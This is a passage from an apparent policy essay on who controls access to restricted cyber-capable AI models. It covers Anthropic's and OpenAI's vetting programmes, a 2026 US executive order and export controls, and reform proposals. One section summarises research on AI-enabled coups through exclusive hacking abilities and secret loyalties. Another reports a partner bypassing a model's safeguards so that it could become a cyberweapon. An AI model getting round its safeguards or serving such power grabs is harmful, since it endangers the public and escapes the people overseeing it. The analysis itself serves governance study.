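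OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less than GPT-5.5, and didn't intend it to be much better at hacking. Approval therefore mostly gave users permission to use abilities that the public model already had. Glasswing partners, by contrast, got a model whose abilities Anthropic didn't sell to the public.

The two companies' user numbers aren't directly comparable. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) put Anthropic's Glasswing at about 40 organisations. In April OpenAI said it was expanding its programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, but those figures covered the whole programme. OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber, its most permissive model at the time, to a smaller group of vetted security companies, organisations and researchers, and didn't say how many there were.

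Some business customers have an arrangement called zero data retention, under which OpenAI doesn't store their requests or the model's answers. This protects customers such as a bank looking for security flaws in its own systems, but it makes misuse harder to investigate. OpenAI warned in April that it might limit the arrangement for its more permissive models, especially when customers reached them through another company's platform. By June, OpenAI explained on its help pages that customers approved for Trusted Access had to arrange zero data retention separately.

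### OpenAI's objection to central decisions

A week after Anthropic announced Glasswing, OpenAI wrote in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it isn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It promised "clear, objective criteria" and more automated checks, so that access would depend less on manual decisions.

A company can decide centrally who gets access by choosing users one by one or by writing the rules that determine who qualifies. OpenAI was moving away from choosing users individually, but it still wrote the rules. Similarly, a driving examiner can't fail people for being unimportant, but someone still decides what the test covers.

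Rules have advantages over a hand-picked list. A security worker at a small hospital could apply to OpenAI without knowing anyone there and find out beforehand what kind of information to provide. Under Glasswing, she would have had to hope that Anthropic noticed her hospital or the companies that made its software.

However, some of OpenAI's criteria were subjective. Its June help page listed four factors: identity and trust, risk, the intended use, and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last is close to Anthropic's preference for organisations whose software many others depend on. Reasonable reviewers could disagree about whether a small hospital strengthens the ecosystem, and OpenAI didn't say how much each factor counted.

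Applicants also couldn't easily find out whether OpenAI had applied its criteria properly. On its troubleshooting page in August, OpenAI told people who failed verification that they could not retry or appeal, and that support staff could not overrule the result or explain it in detail. Someone OpenAI rejected because of a misread passport would have received much the same answer as someone it suspected of a crime. OpenAI could also suspend a customer's access "in its sole discretion".

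### The two programmes compared

| | Project Glasswing | Trusted Access for Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Importance of the organisation's software; unspecified security requirements | Identity, risk, intended use and benefit to cybersecurity |
| Way in | Anthropic's choice, with an application route for open-source maintainers | Application, with invitations for some higher levels |
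| Reasons for refusal | Anthropic described no procedure for giving them | No detailed reasons from support staff |
| Appeal | Anthropic described none | None as of August |
| Reach | About 50 organisations in April and 200 in June | Thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, as announced in April |

OpenAI's programme did better than Anthropic's on published criteria and reach. Neither company did well at giving reasons for decisions or allowing appeals, which matter most to an applicant who has been unfairly rejected.

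The risk of misuse is harder to compare. Thousands of individual accounts give criminals more chances to steal a password or use a false identity, so from June OpenAI required stronger login protection for individual users of its most permissive models. It later found a technical fault in its verification process and withdrew access from the affected individual accounts, but did not say how many there were. Anthropic had fewer users to watch, but a leak could do more damage because its model was more capable. Fortune (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that a group had gained unauthorised access to Mythos Preview partly through a contractor. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of access through a vendor.

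### Anthropic as arbiter

Critics objected more to Anthropic's power to choose users than to its particular choices. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, told Politico he was deeply concerned that technology companies rather than regulators were deciding how to handle these risks. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament who helped shape the EU's code of practice, also worried about private control and called for disclosure rules and oversight.

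Even a well-meaning company would struggle with these choices, because reasonable people can disagree about which defenders matter most. An American developer may prioritise the companies whose products Americans use, while someone in a smaller country may prefer the national cybersecurity agency. The choices also affect people who aren't Anthropic's customers or neighbours, and those people had no say in who should come first.

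The choice of users also affects competition. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, could use Mythos Preview while competitors outside the programme could not. Axios makes the same criticism of OpenAI, and notes that selective access lets both companies make money from models they consider too dangerous to sell freely.

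Outsiders also couldn't be sure why Anthropic had admitted so few organisations. Some White House advisers, including the investor David Sacks, speculated that a shortage of computing power was part of the reason. A shortage would justify limiting how many organisations got access, but it wouldn't make Anthropic the right judge of which should get it first.

### Exclusive abilities and the risk of a coup

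*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes a more serious worry, that whoever controls a very capable model could use it to take control of a country. People who seize power have normally needed soldiers, officials and others to cooperate, and any of them can refuse. If AI systems could do the same work, a small group would need far fewer people to cooperate.

Davidson and colleagues identify three dangers: leaders could build AI systems that are loyal only to them, someone could build a secret loyalty into systems that others trust, and a small group could have exclusive access to abilities useful in a coup, such as planning, developing weapons or hacking. The third danger applies most directly to restricted models. For example, if an army depended on autonomous weapons, a group with much better hacking tools than everyone else could disable some and take over others.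 It would only have to stop enough of the army from resisting at the decisive moment.

Mythos Preview was far from this. It failed to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system, and the UK institute could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended targets. The concern is more what would happen if developers handled much stronger models in the same way.

Glasswing could reduce the risk of a coup as well as add to it. Davidson and colleagues propose, among other remedies, sharing powerful abilities among several independent groups so that none has them alone. Anthropic's staff had been using early versions of the model for six weeks before the announcement. Giving fifty outside organisations access made its abilities less exclusive, and anyone planning a coup could no longer exploit the flaws those organisations repaired. But Anthropic could switch off the partners'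 access, so they couldn't check its power as independently as organisations that held the model's weights could.

Publishing the weights would have ended this dependence, but it would also have let any criminal with enough computing power run the models. Giving one government control over access is risky too, because heads of state can also attempt coups. These risks are a reason to divide control among several decision-makers who can restrain each other, which neither Glasswing nor Trusted Access did.

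### The argument for a head start

Anthropic argues that somebody had to get access to Mythos first. It expected many other companies to have equally capable models within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards against misuse. Until then, the makers of important software could use it to find and fix flaws before attackers had the same tools. Anthropic reported in June that its first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

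This defence is strongest for software that many people use. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let attackers crash machines remotely. OpenBSD's maintainers fixed the flaw, which protects everyone who installs the update, including organisations that Anthropic never admitted. An Indian payment company would benefit in the same way if Microsoft fixed a flaw in Windows. But nobody in Glasswing would search the payment company's own code, so the company got no head start in fixing that code.

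Wider access would not have solved everything either. Anthropic argued that finding flaws now took less time than the human work of confirming them, reporting them and distributing repairs. Thousands more users could have overwhelmed volunteer maintainers with reports. But Anthropic also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. By June it had admitted 200, at most one in a thousand of them.

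A head start can also justify restricting access only temporarily. If competitors needed six months to catch up, an organisation that waited five months for access would have only one month to use it before they did. Anthropic's defence supports admitting the most important software makers first, but it doesn't explain why the others had so little information about when and how they would get access.

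### How the programmes changed by autumn

On 6 October, six months after announcing Glasswing, Anthropic moved its members into an expanded version of its existing Cyber Verification Program. Security professionals can now apply for Mythos models with reduced safeguards, and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three levels:

- **Defense Access:** individuals and organisations can apply, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days. It covers work such as analysing malicious software and responding to attacks.
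- **Red Team Access:** only organisations can apply, for up to 75 users who carry out authorised attacks to test defences.
- **Specialized Access:** up to 25 users per organisation can test critical systems such as power grids. Anthropic reviews these applications together with the US government.

Anthropic's criteria are now more detailed than OpenAI's. A small testing firm, for example, can qualify for Red Team Access if it has been registered as a business for at least a year, publishes information about its services, has at least two certified testers, and can supply recent evidence of its work. Meeting these conditions doesn't guarantee approval, but the firm can see which ones it doesn't meet. Anthropic requires participants to let it retain their data, with some exceptions. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, though Anthropic doesn't describe a way to appeal to anyone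 outside the company.

OpenAI has become stricter in some ways. Under Daybreak, its current scheme, verified individuals can apply for the Blue level but not for Red. Individual users also need a physical security key, and people in some regions can't join. OpenAI's newest models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, keep their standard safeguards for Blue users. An organisation needs separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber even if it already has Red. By November, OpenAI offered some rejected applicants another attempt at verification, but support staff still couldn't overrule a decision or explain the checks behind it.

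## The United States government and access decisions in 2026

In June 2026 the US government began to influence who could use Anthropic's and OpenAI's strongest models, a choice the two companies had previously made themselves. Shevlane had suggested a similar role for government when he compared AI with alcohol, which governments regulate without running the shops. But alcohol laws are public and apply to every shop, whereas the Trump administration relied on private letters, requests to individual companies and a set of rules that it has refused to publish.

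### What the executive order set up

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. He had abandoned an earlier draft that gave the government 90 days of access to each new model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The final text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, allows up to 30 days.

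Officials had 60 days to create classified tests of how well AI models can hack, and to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic spy agency, makes that decision after consulting other officials. As written, the order would not cover a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was poor at hacking.

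Officials also had to design a voluntary framework that would let a developer do three things:

- ask the government whether an unreleased model is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners
- work with the government to select the trusted partners that get early access

Under the order, the 30 days are counted back from the planned release to partners, though news reports often describe them as a period before public release. A developer that handed over a model on 1 March might give it to partners on 31 March and to the public some weeks later.

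The order also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models where appropriate. Anthropic had mostly left small organisations like these out of Project Glasswing.

Under one clause, nothing in this part of the order authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. That clause limits only what officials can do under this part of the order, and another leaves agencies all the powers they have under other laws. Under a third, the order gives nobody a right they can enforce in court, so a company that the government treats unfairly cannot sue for a breach of the order itself.

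### The export controls on Anthropic

The Commerce Department used one of those other powers ten days later. Anthropic received a letter about Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to a court filing by Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that is suing the government for records (*Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion*, 2026). In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model and threatened criminal and civil penalties, but didn't explain why this was necessary (News Times, 2026, republishing a Bloomberg report).

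The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The two sides disagreed about what had gone wrong. David Sacks, who had been Trump's adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that could turn the model into a working cyberweapon. He said Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method was narrow and had revealed only a few minor flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, quotes a cybersecurity researcher who reviewed the findings and thought the testers had asked only what defenders would normally ask. Neither side published enough for outsiders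 to tell which account was right.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 |
| 12 June | Commerce restricts foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdraws both |
| 23 June | A customer, Legion LegalTech, sues the government |
| 26 June | Commerce clears more than 100 organisations for Mythos 5; OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 to selected partners |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls, and Anthropic starts restoring access |
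| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public |
| 14 July | The White House announces Gold Eagle |
| 31 July | Date on the finished framework |
| 4 August | The White House discusses the framework with companies |
| 1 September | Protect Democracy sues for the framework and related records |
| 30 October | The government withholds all 30 records it found |

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes. The letter exempted the organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 stayed restricted, even though it has the same weights as Mythos 5 and more safeguards. The government evidently trusted a short list of users more than the safeguards on a public product.

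Anthropic worked with the government instead of challenging the controls in court, and the Commerce Department lifted them on 30 June. Before then, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), Anthropic changed its privacy policy to let it collect data on users' citizenship. This data could let the company obey a similar order in future without cutting off Americans. It would also make it easier for the government to restrict a model by nationality.

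### How OpenAI came to limit GPT-5.6

OpenAI received no public order. When it announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the company said the government had asked it to start with a small group of trusted partners, and that it had shared their names with officials. The government approved the users one by one, according to an AFP report in Khaleej Times, *US allows limited access to Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that this wasn't "quite the process that we think is optimal", but that officials were doing a good job overall in a difficult situation.

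The public release came 13 days later, on 9 July. The day before, Axios had reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light", according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. The think tank argues that OpenAI's agreement can hardly have been voluntary when the government had forced a competitor's models offline two weeks before.

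A July hearing in Congress supports this view. Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls. S&P Global (2026) reports that a congressman asked him whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew the government had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the path in the executive order. A company can legally decline a request of this kind, but it has to consider that the government might then limit the dissemination of its models.

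### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick's first letter was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department regularly sends such letters about sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, and doesn't publish them. Kessler told Congress that other departments had not reviewed the letter to Anthropic, and that the law didn't require such a review.

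The letter cited two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown examines in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a law that allows temporary controls on new technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks there was a factual basis for worrying about those services, but knows of no precedent for using the regulation against every foreigner in the world.

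Export law applies to ordinary customers only if using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives reasons to doubt that it does. A customer sends a question and gets an answer, but never sees the weights or the code. The bureau advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export if it transferred no technology or source code.

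The Commerce Department could reply that customers can copy a model by distillation, so access gives them some of the technology. The Harvard essay answers by comparing models to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which is translated into object code for a computer to run. With enough effort, someone can reconstruct the source code from the object code, but the regulations still don't treat giving the object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export. It is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to a model an export.

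Rozenshtein, a law professor, thought the government's authority was plausible. He suggested that some of a model's answers might be controlled technology, for example if they contained information needed for a cyberattack. He wrote this before Bloomberg published the letter, which covered the two models as a whole rather than particular kinds of answer. He also pointed out that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought the department didn't already have this power. Based on the published arguments, the controls look legally weak for ordinary customers but stronger for employees who handle the weights.

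Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued the US government over the order. It argued that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the order went beyond the export law, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls a week later, which gave Legion most of what it had asked for but left open whether the order was legal.

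### Gold Eagle and the partner lists

The executive order also called for a clearinghouse to coordinate efforts to find software flaws and distribute fixes. The White House announced it as Gold Eagle on 14 July. K&L Gates (2026), another law firm, describes it as a voluntary programme that imposes no licensing requirement and leaves the separate process for frontier models unchanged.

Three days after the announcement, CNBC gave a different account, summarised in The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. Two people familiar with the matter said that Anthropic and OpenAI would now need explicit government approval for the lists of partners allowed to use their cyber models. One of them said the White House would give this approval through Gold Eagle. A White House official replied that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that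 companies take part voluntarily.

Evidence from October supports CNBC on the main point. After Protect Democracy sued, the government had to list the records it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that 28 of the 30 are emails or letters telling AI companies which trusted partners the government had cleared for early access to a covered model. The partners came from confidential customer lists that the companies had submitted to the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office.

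The government therefore does clear partners, whatever term it uses. But the first of these messages was sent on 25 June, almost three weeks before Gold Eagle began, so Gold Eagle can't have been the original channel. The list of records also doesn't show whether officials ever rejected anyone.

### The framework nobody outside can read

The framework was ready by the order's deadline of 1 August. On 4 August the White House discussed it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies, but didn't plan to publish it. An unnamed official told Axios that the government wouldn't "broadcast" something to everyone just because it was unclassified. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected to having "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important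 technology.

What the public knows about the framework comes mostly from people who attended meetings or heard about them.

| Subject | Known or reported | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Closed models with leading abilities that could threaten national security | How officials define these terms, and the score that makes a model "covered" |
| Length of review | Up to 30 days | What happens if officials find a problem or need more time |
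| Who decides | The NSA director on whether a model is covered; officials from several agencies in the review | Who makes the final decision when they disagree |
| Trusted partners | The government clears names that companies submit | The names, the criteria, and whether foreign governments can qualify |
| Refusals | Nothing | Whether anyone gets reasons or can appeal |

During the review, the developer reportedly has to keep the model in a secure environment, log all access to it and limit its use by employees. This rule could improve safety considerably. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, notes that earlier regulatory proposals had often overlooked the use of unreleased models inside companies. An unreleased model had just carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face. But outsiders can't check whether companies follow the rule,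 and a 30-day restriction shortly before launch wouldn't cover the months when a developer is still building and testing a model.

Protect Democracy had asked for the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to government records with some exceptions. In September the government agreed to a narrower request, but on 30 October it withheld all 60 pages it had found. Seven of those pages are the framework. Another seven are a draft of the executive order from May, which the government identified as its only record of the legal authority for the framework and Gold Eagle. The public therefore can't see the programme's rules or the legal argument for it.

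The government gave several reasons for withholding the framework, including the exception for classified information. It is unclear how this fits with the August remark implying that the framework was unclassified. The executive order calls only for the tests to be classified. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's reasons by early November.

Reviews have continued under the unpublished rules. In September Altman said OpenAI had submitted its new Astra model, and called the process "productive", a warmer description than he gave in June. The process may have improved, but a company that needs the government's goodwill also has a reason to be polite about it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the administration nor the companies have to publish the results of a review or even say that one took place.

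The government's testing centre has also become less open. Kessler had told Congress that the centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, was responsible for assessing models. *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press report in La Nación, describes a centre with no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It has stopped publishing its research, and officials have asked it to report informally to a White House office. Supporters of the change hope it will bring the centre more influence and money, while critics fear that politicians will alter its findings.

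### The administration's case for secrecy

The administration says that companies take part voluntarily and that disclosure would endanger national security. In its letter of 30 October, it claimed that releasing the withheld records could cause "grave damage".

Secrecy is reasonable for some of this material. A developer that knew the exact test questions could train a model to score just below the threshold. A list of organisations with access to a powerful hacking tool would show attackers whom to target, and some Glasswing partners asked Anthropic for confidentiality for that reason. The companies' customer lists are also valuable to competitors.

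These reasons don't apply to most of what a rejected company would want to know. An attacker would learn little from a 30-day deadline for officials to answer, or from the address for appeals. The government could have blacked out the sensitive parts of the framework and published the rest, but it claimed that no part of any of the 30 records was fit for release.

Kessler also defended the general approach when a congressman asked whether Congress should look more closely at the bureau's policies, saying he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security". Officials can act on a new danger faster with a private letter than with a public rule, which might take months. But speed mattered less for the framework, because the administration had two months to write it and meant it to cover future models.

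### Objections from left, right and industry

The Center for American Progress accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and even that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. It objects to one person having this power in secret. It imagines the administration naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner shortly before an election, but not its Democratic counterpart. The Republicans would then have a more capable model for their campaign, and the public might never find out. The administration could also hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. There is no evidence that either has happened, but outsiders would have trouble noticing if it did, because the names and criteria are secret.

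The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that usually opposes regulation for different reasons, reached much the same conclusion in October. It complained that the government has no set criteria, no threshold to meet before acting, no duty to publish its reasons and no appeals process. It fears that a president could use the power to punish a company whose model seems "too woke". Emil Michael, the vice chair of the president's new AI task force, had said that the government would probably use export controls again on a company that didn't "cooperate".

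Anthropic has reason to take such fears seriously. In February the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Fortune (2026) reports that a federal judge, Rita Lin, ruled in August that the Pentagon had acted illegally by punishing the company for its criticism. The ruling doesn't prove that the export controls were also retaliation, since Lutnick's department had a specific security concern, though its importance is disputed.

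Smaller developers worry about their position in the market. According to Nolan, only a handful of companies were present when officials explained the framework, and others learned about it second-hand. Companies that publish their models' weights don't know whether they could submit a model. The exclusion spares them a delay of up to 30 days, but a bank choosing between two models might prefer the one the government has examined. The exclusion also exempts Chinese open-weight models, which worry the US government more than most.

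Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that the government had done none of the preparation needed for such decisions. He called the result an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" in comments that PYMNTS reproduces. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also describes the order as a preapproval system in practice, which its writer had predicted when Trump signed the order.

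### What changed when the government took over

The new arrangement gives the US government more power over access than either company had. When Anthropic kept the EU's cybersecurity agency waiting, European officials could talk to OpenAI. An organisation that the US government refuses to clear can't get access from another American company in the scheme. Its main alternative is an open-weight model, which would be somewhat less capable.

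The public also knows less about who has access. Anthropic named eleven of its first Glasswing partners and gave a general reason for choosing them. OpenAI published the factors it considered. The government has released neither names nor criteria. One reason it gives is that the companies' own customer lists are confidential.

In other respects a government is easier to hold to account than a company. Members of Congress questioned Kessler in public about five weeks after the letter to Anthropic. Legion could ask a court to cancel the order, whereas a customer that OpenAI cuts off usually has to rely on its contract. Even the date and length of the framework are public only because of the Freedom of Information Act, which applies to the government but not to Anthropic or OpenAI. Two lawsuits over the government's treatment of Anthropic's models and business were under way by the end of June,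 so Cato goes too far when it writes that a company has no way to turn to the courts.

But these checks worked slowly. The controls lasted 18 days, and the Pentagon case took about six months to reach a ruling. A company that is losing sales every day will usually do better by negotiating, as Anthropic did, but then there is no ruling to guide the next dispute.

### Safeguards for government decisions

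Most critics accept that the government should have some power over dangerous models. Anthropic said on the day of the letter that government should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts". Rozenshtein also wants Congress to set standards and define a process. The main proposals concern criteria, reasons, time limits and court review, and each would have changed what happened in June.

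With published criteria, Anthropic and OpenAI would have known before release whether their models needed a licence. Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could use a public category of export controls, applying to every developer, to describe the technical features it is concerned about. The NSA could keep its test classified and still disclose what kinds of hacking it tests for and what follows from a high score, just as exam boards publish a syllabus but not the questions. Criteria for partners could include security standards and the importance of the systems they protect.

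Written reasons would have helped settle whether Fable 5's safeguards had a serious flaw or a minor one. Just Security wants the Commerce Department to publicly explain the threat and the steps that would remove it. If the details would help attackers, the department could share them confidentially with the company and publish a summary. Officials should also tell a bank or water company why they removed it from a partner list, because it might be able to fix the cause, such as weak login protection.

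A time limit should specify what happens when it expires. The executive order allows up to 30 days of access but doesn't state what happens after that, and Lutnick's first letter applied "until further notice". The Center for American Progress proposes a clear but temporary power to restrict a model. For example, officials could block a model immediately, but the block would end after 14 days unless they had justified it in writing. This would still let the government act within hours in an emergency.

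The Center for American Progress also wants access to the courts and possibly a way for Congress to overrule a restriction. A judge can read classified evidence in private, so secrecy need not prevent a review. But courts would be too slow and expensive for most rejected partners. A small utility would get more use from an appeal to officials who had not made the original decision, with a deadline of a week or two. Representative Lori Trahan, who is co-sponsoring the FRONTIER Act, would move all oversight from the national security agencies to a civilian one, "where it can be seen and questioned".

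## Independent bodies as decision-makers

Most proposals for improving the US government's decisions about access leave those decisions with federal officials. A country could instead give the decisions to a body that neither sells AI models nor takes orders from the head of government. The EU already does this for access to data held by large online platforms. Under the FRONTIER Act, a US bill, licensed private organisations would judge the safety measures of the biggest AI developers but wouldn't choose who uses a model.

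### A shared repository, regulatory markets and access tiers

In 2022, Shevlane proposed an outside body that would host models from many developers in a central repository, a "GitHub for structured access", after the website where programmers share code. Its experts would decide which abilities each user could have and check that users followed the rules. Without such a body, a university laboratory that wanted to control how people used its model would have to build and run a cloud service, which it might not be able to afford.

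Such a repository could take access decisions away from developers, because it would run the models itself. But OpenAI and Anthropic have their own servers and don't need it. Unless a law forced them to use it, the repository would have the least influence over the models that worry people most. Holding many developers' weights in one place would also make it an attractive target for thieves.

Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a different arrangement in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set goals, such as a maximum acceptable risk of a serious accident, and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to hire one of these regulators, and the regulators would compete to find better or cheaper methods. The government would withdraw the licence of any regulator that did badly. The FRONTIER Act borrows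 much of this plan, although its private organisations would mostly assess and recommend rather than regulate.

Toh and Jain took up the question of users again in autumn 2026, proposing three tiers of access that regulators would administer. Anyone could download the models in the lowest tier, which would be for learning. In the middle tier, researchers and businesses would get more capable models, but would have to identify themselves as the risk rose. Only vetted organisations could use the strongest models, through a service that would record their activity.

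A model would go into the highest tier that any of four measures puts it in: its capability, its autonomy, the field it is used in, and its purpose and safety record. A mathematics tutor for schools might belong in the lowest tier by purpose, but its autonomy alone would push it towards the top tier if it could also work for long periods with authority to act on other computer systems. This would stop a company from getting easier treatment by describing a powerful model as educational.

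Toh and Jain want international rules to come from a standards body like the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical protocols. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because companies follow those protocols so that their products can connect with everyone else's. A company that ignored an access tier could still connect its products, and might gain customers.

### How Article 40 gives researchers platform data

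Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online services, shows how a regulator can choose who gets access to something a company would prefer to keep private. It covers data from platforms such as Facebook, TikTok and YouTube, but doesn't give anyone access to an AI model. For example, a researcher might ask for data on how often TikTok's recommendations showed teenagers videos about extreme dieting.

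The procedure for non-public data began on 29 October 2025, when the European Commission's detailed rules took effect. A researcher can apply to the regulator in her own country or in the country where the platform has its EU base. Her own regulator can make a first assessment, but the regulator in the platform's country decides. Meta, Google, TikTok and X all have their EU bases in Ireland, so the Irish media regulator makes an unusually large share of the important decisions.

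To pass the vetting, the researcher must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose who funds the work. She must show that she can keep the data secure and that she needs it to study systemic risks in the EU or the measures against them. She must promise to publish her results free of charge. These conditions are much more specific than OpenAI's criteria for its cyber models.

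If the regulator approves the application, it sends the platform a formal request with a deadline. It also decides how the researcher will access the data. Less sensitive data can go to her directly, while other data may have to stay in a secure system that she uses remotely.

The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes. It can argue it doesn't have the data, or that access would seriously endanger its security or confidential information, especially trade secrets. But it must also suggest another way to provide the data, or other data that would be good enough for the research. TikTok, for instance, could say the dieting study would expose its ranking formula, and instead offer figures on how often each video appeared. The regulator has another 15 days to decide. A platform that still disagrees can ask for mediation, and one that refuses to comply risks a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide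 annual revenue.

Article 40 handles trade secrets better than a simple exception does. California's SB 53 gives the virologist who doubts a redaction nothing in place of the redacted information. Under a rule like Article 40, the company would have to offer her an alternative, such as running her test in a secure enclave, and someone other than the company would decide whether that was enough.

But the procedure is slow. The regulator has up to 80 working days to decide on a complete application, so someone who applied on the first day might have waited until late February 2026 before the platform received a request. The Commission has already enforced a simpler part of Article 40, which lets researchers use publicly available data without a regulator's prior approval. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing this kind of research.

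Some AI services can fall under the Act. It covers platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the Commission has formally designated, including any AI features built into them. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into how X had deployed the chatbot Grok. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function for the six months to September 2025, well above the threshold. Even if a service is covered, a researcher could ask for data about what the chatbot told people, but not for a copy of the model or a version without safeguards.

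Extending the procedure to models would also make vetting harder. A researcher with data about old videos can breach people's privacy, but one with a model that is good at hacking can use it to attack a hospital. A regulator would have to assess what the researcher might do with the model as well as how well she would protect it.

### Which developers the FRONTIER Act would cover

The FRONTIER Act began as part of a longer draft in June 2026. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the 269-page draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, introduced the Act as a narrower bill on 23 July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party and shows that the bill went to two House committees.

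The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, sorts developers into three tiers. Developers in a higher tier also have all the duties of the tiers below.

| Developer | Conditions | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier | Also had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; register with the government |
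| Very large frontier | Had over $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion in the same period | Hire a licensed independent verification organisation |

*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, presents the tiers as a way to spare smaller innovators from red tape. But a developer has to meet both financial conditions to be placed above the lowest tier, so an independent company that had spent $20 billion on a very capable model without selling anything would be in the lowest tier, with no auditor or verifier.

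A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise the thresholds but not lower them. This could become a problem as developers learn to train capable models with less computation. Toh and Jain warn that computation becomes a less reliable guide to capability as methods improve. If a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ calculations turned out to be dangerous, Congress would have to change the law to cover its developer.

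### What a licensed verifier would judge

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* explains that under the bill, an auditor certifies that a company follows its own framework, while a verifier assesses whether the framework is good enough. If a company promised to test its models for biological risks once a year and did so, the auditor would have no objection, but the verifier could object that yearly testing is too infrequent for a company that releases a new model every two months.

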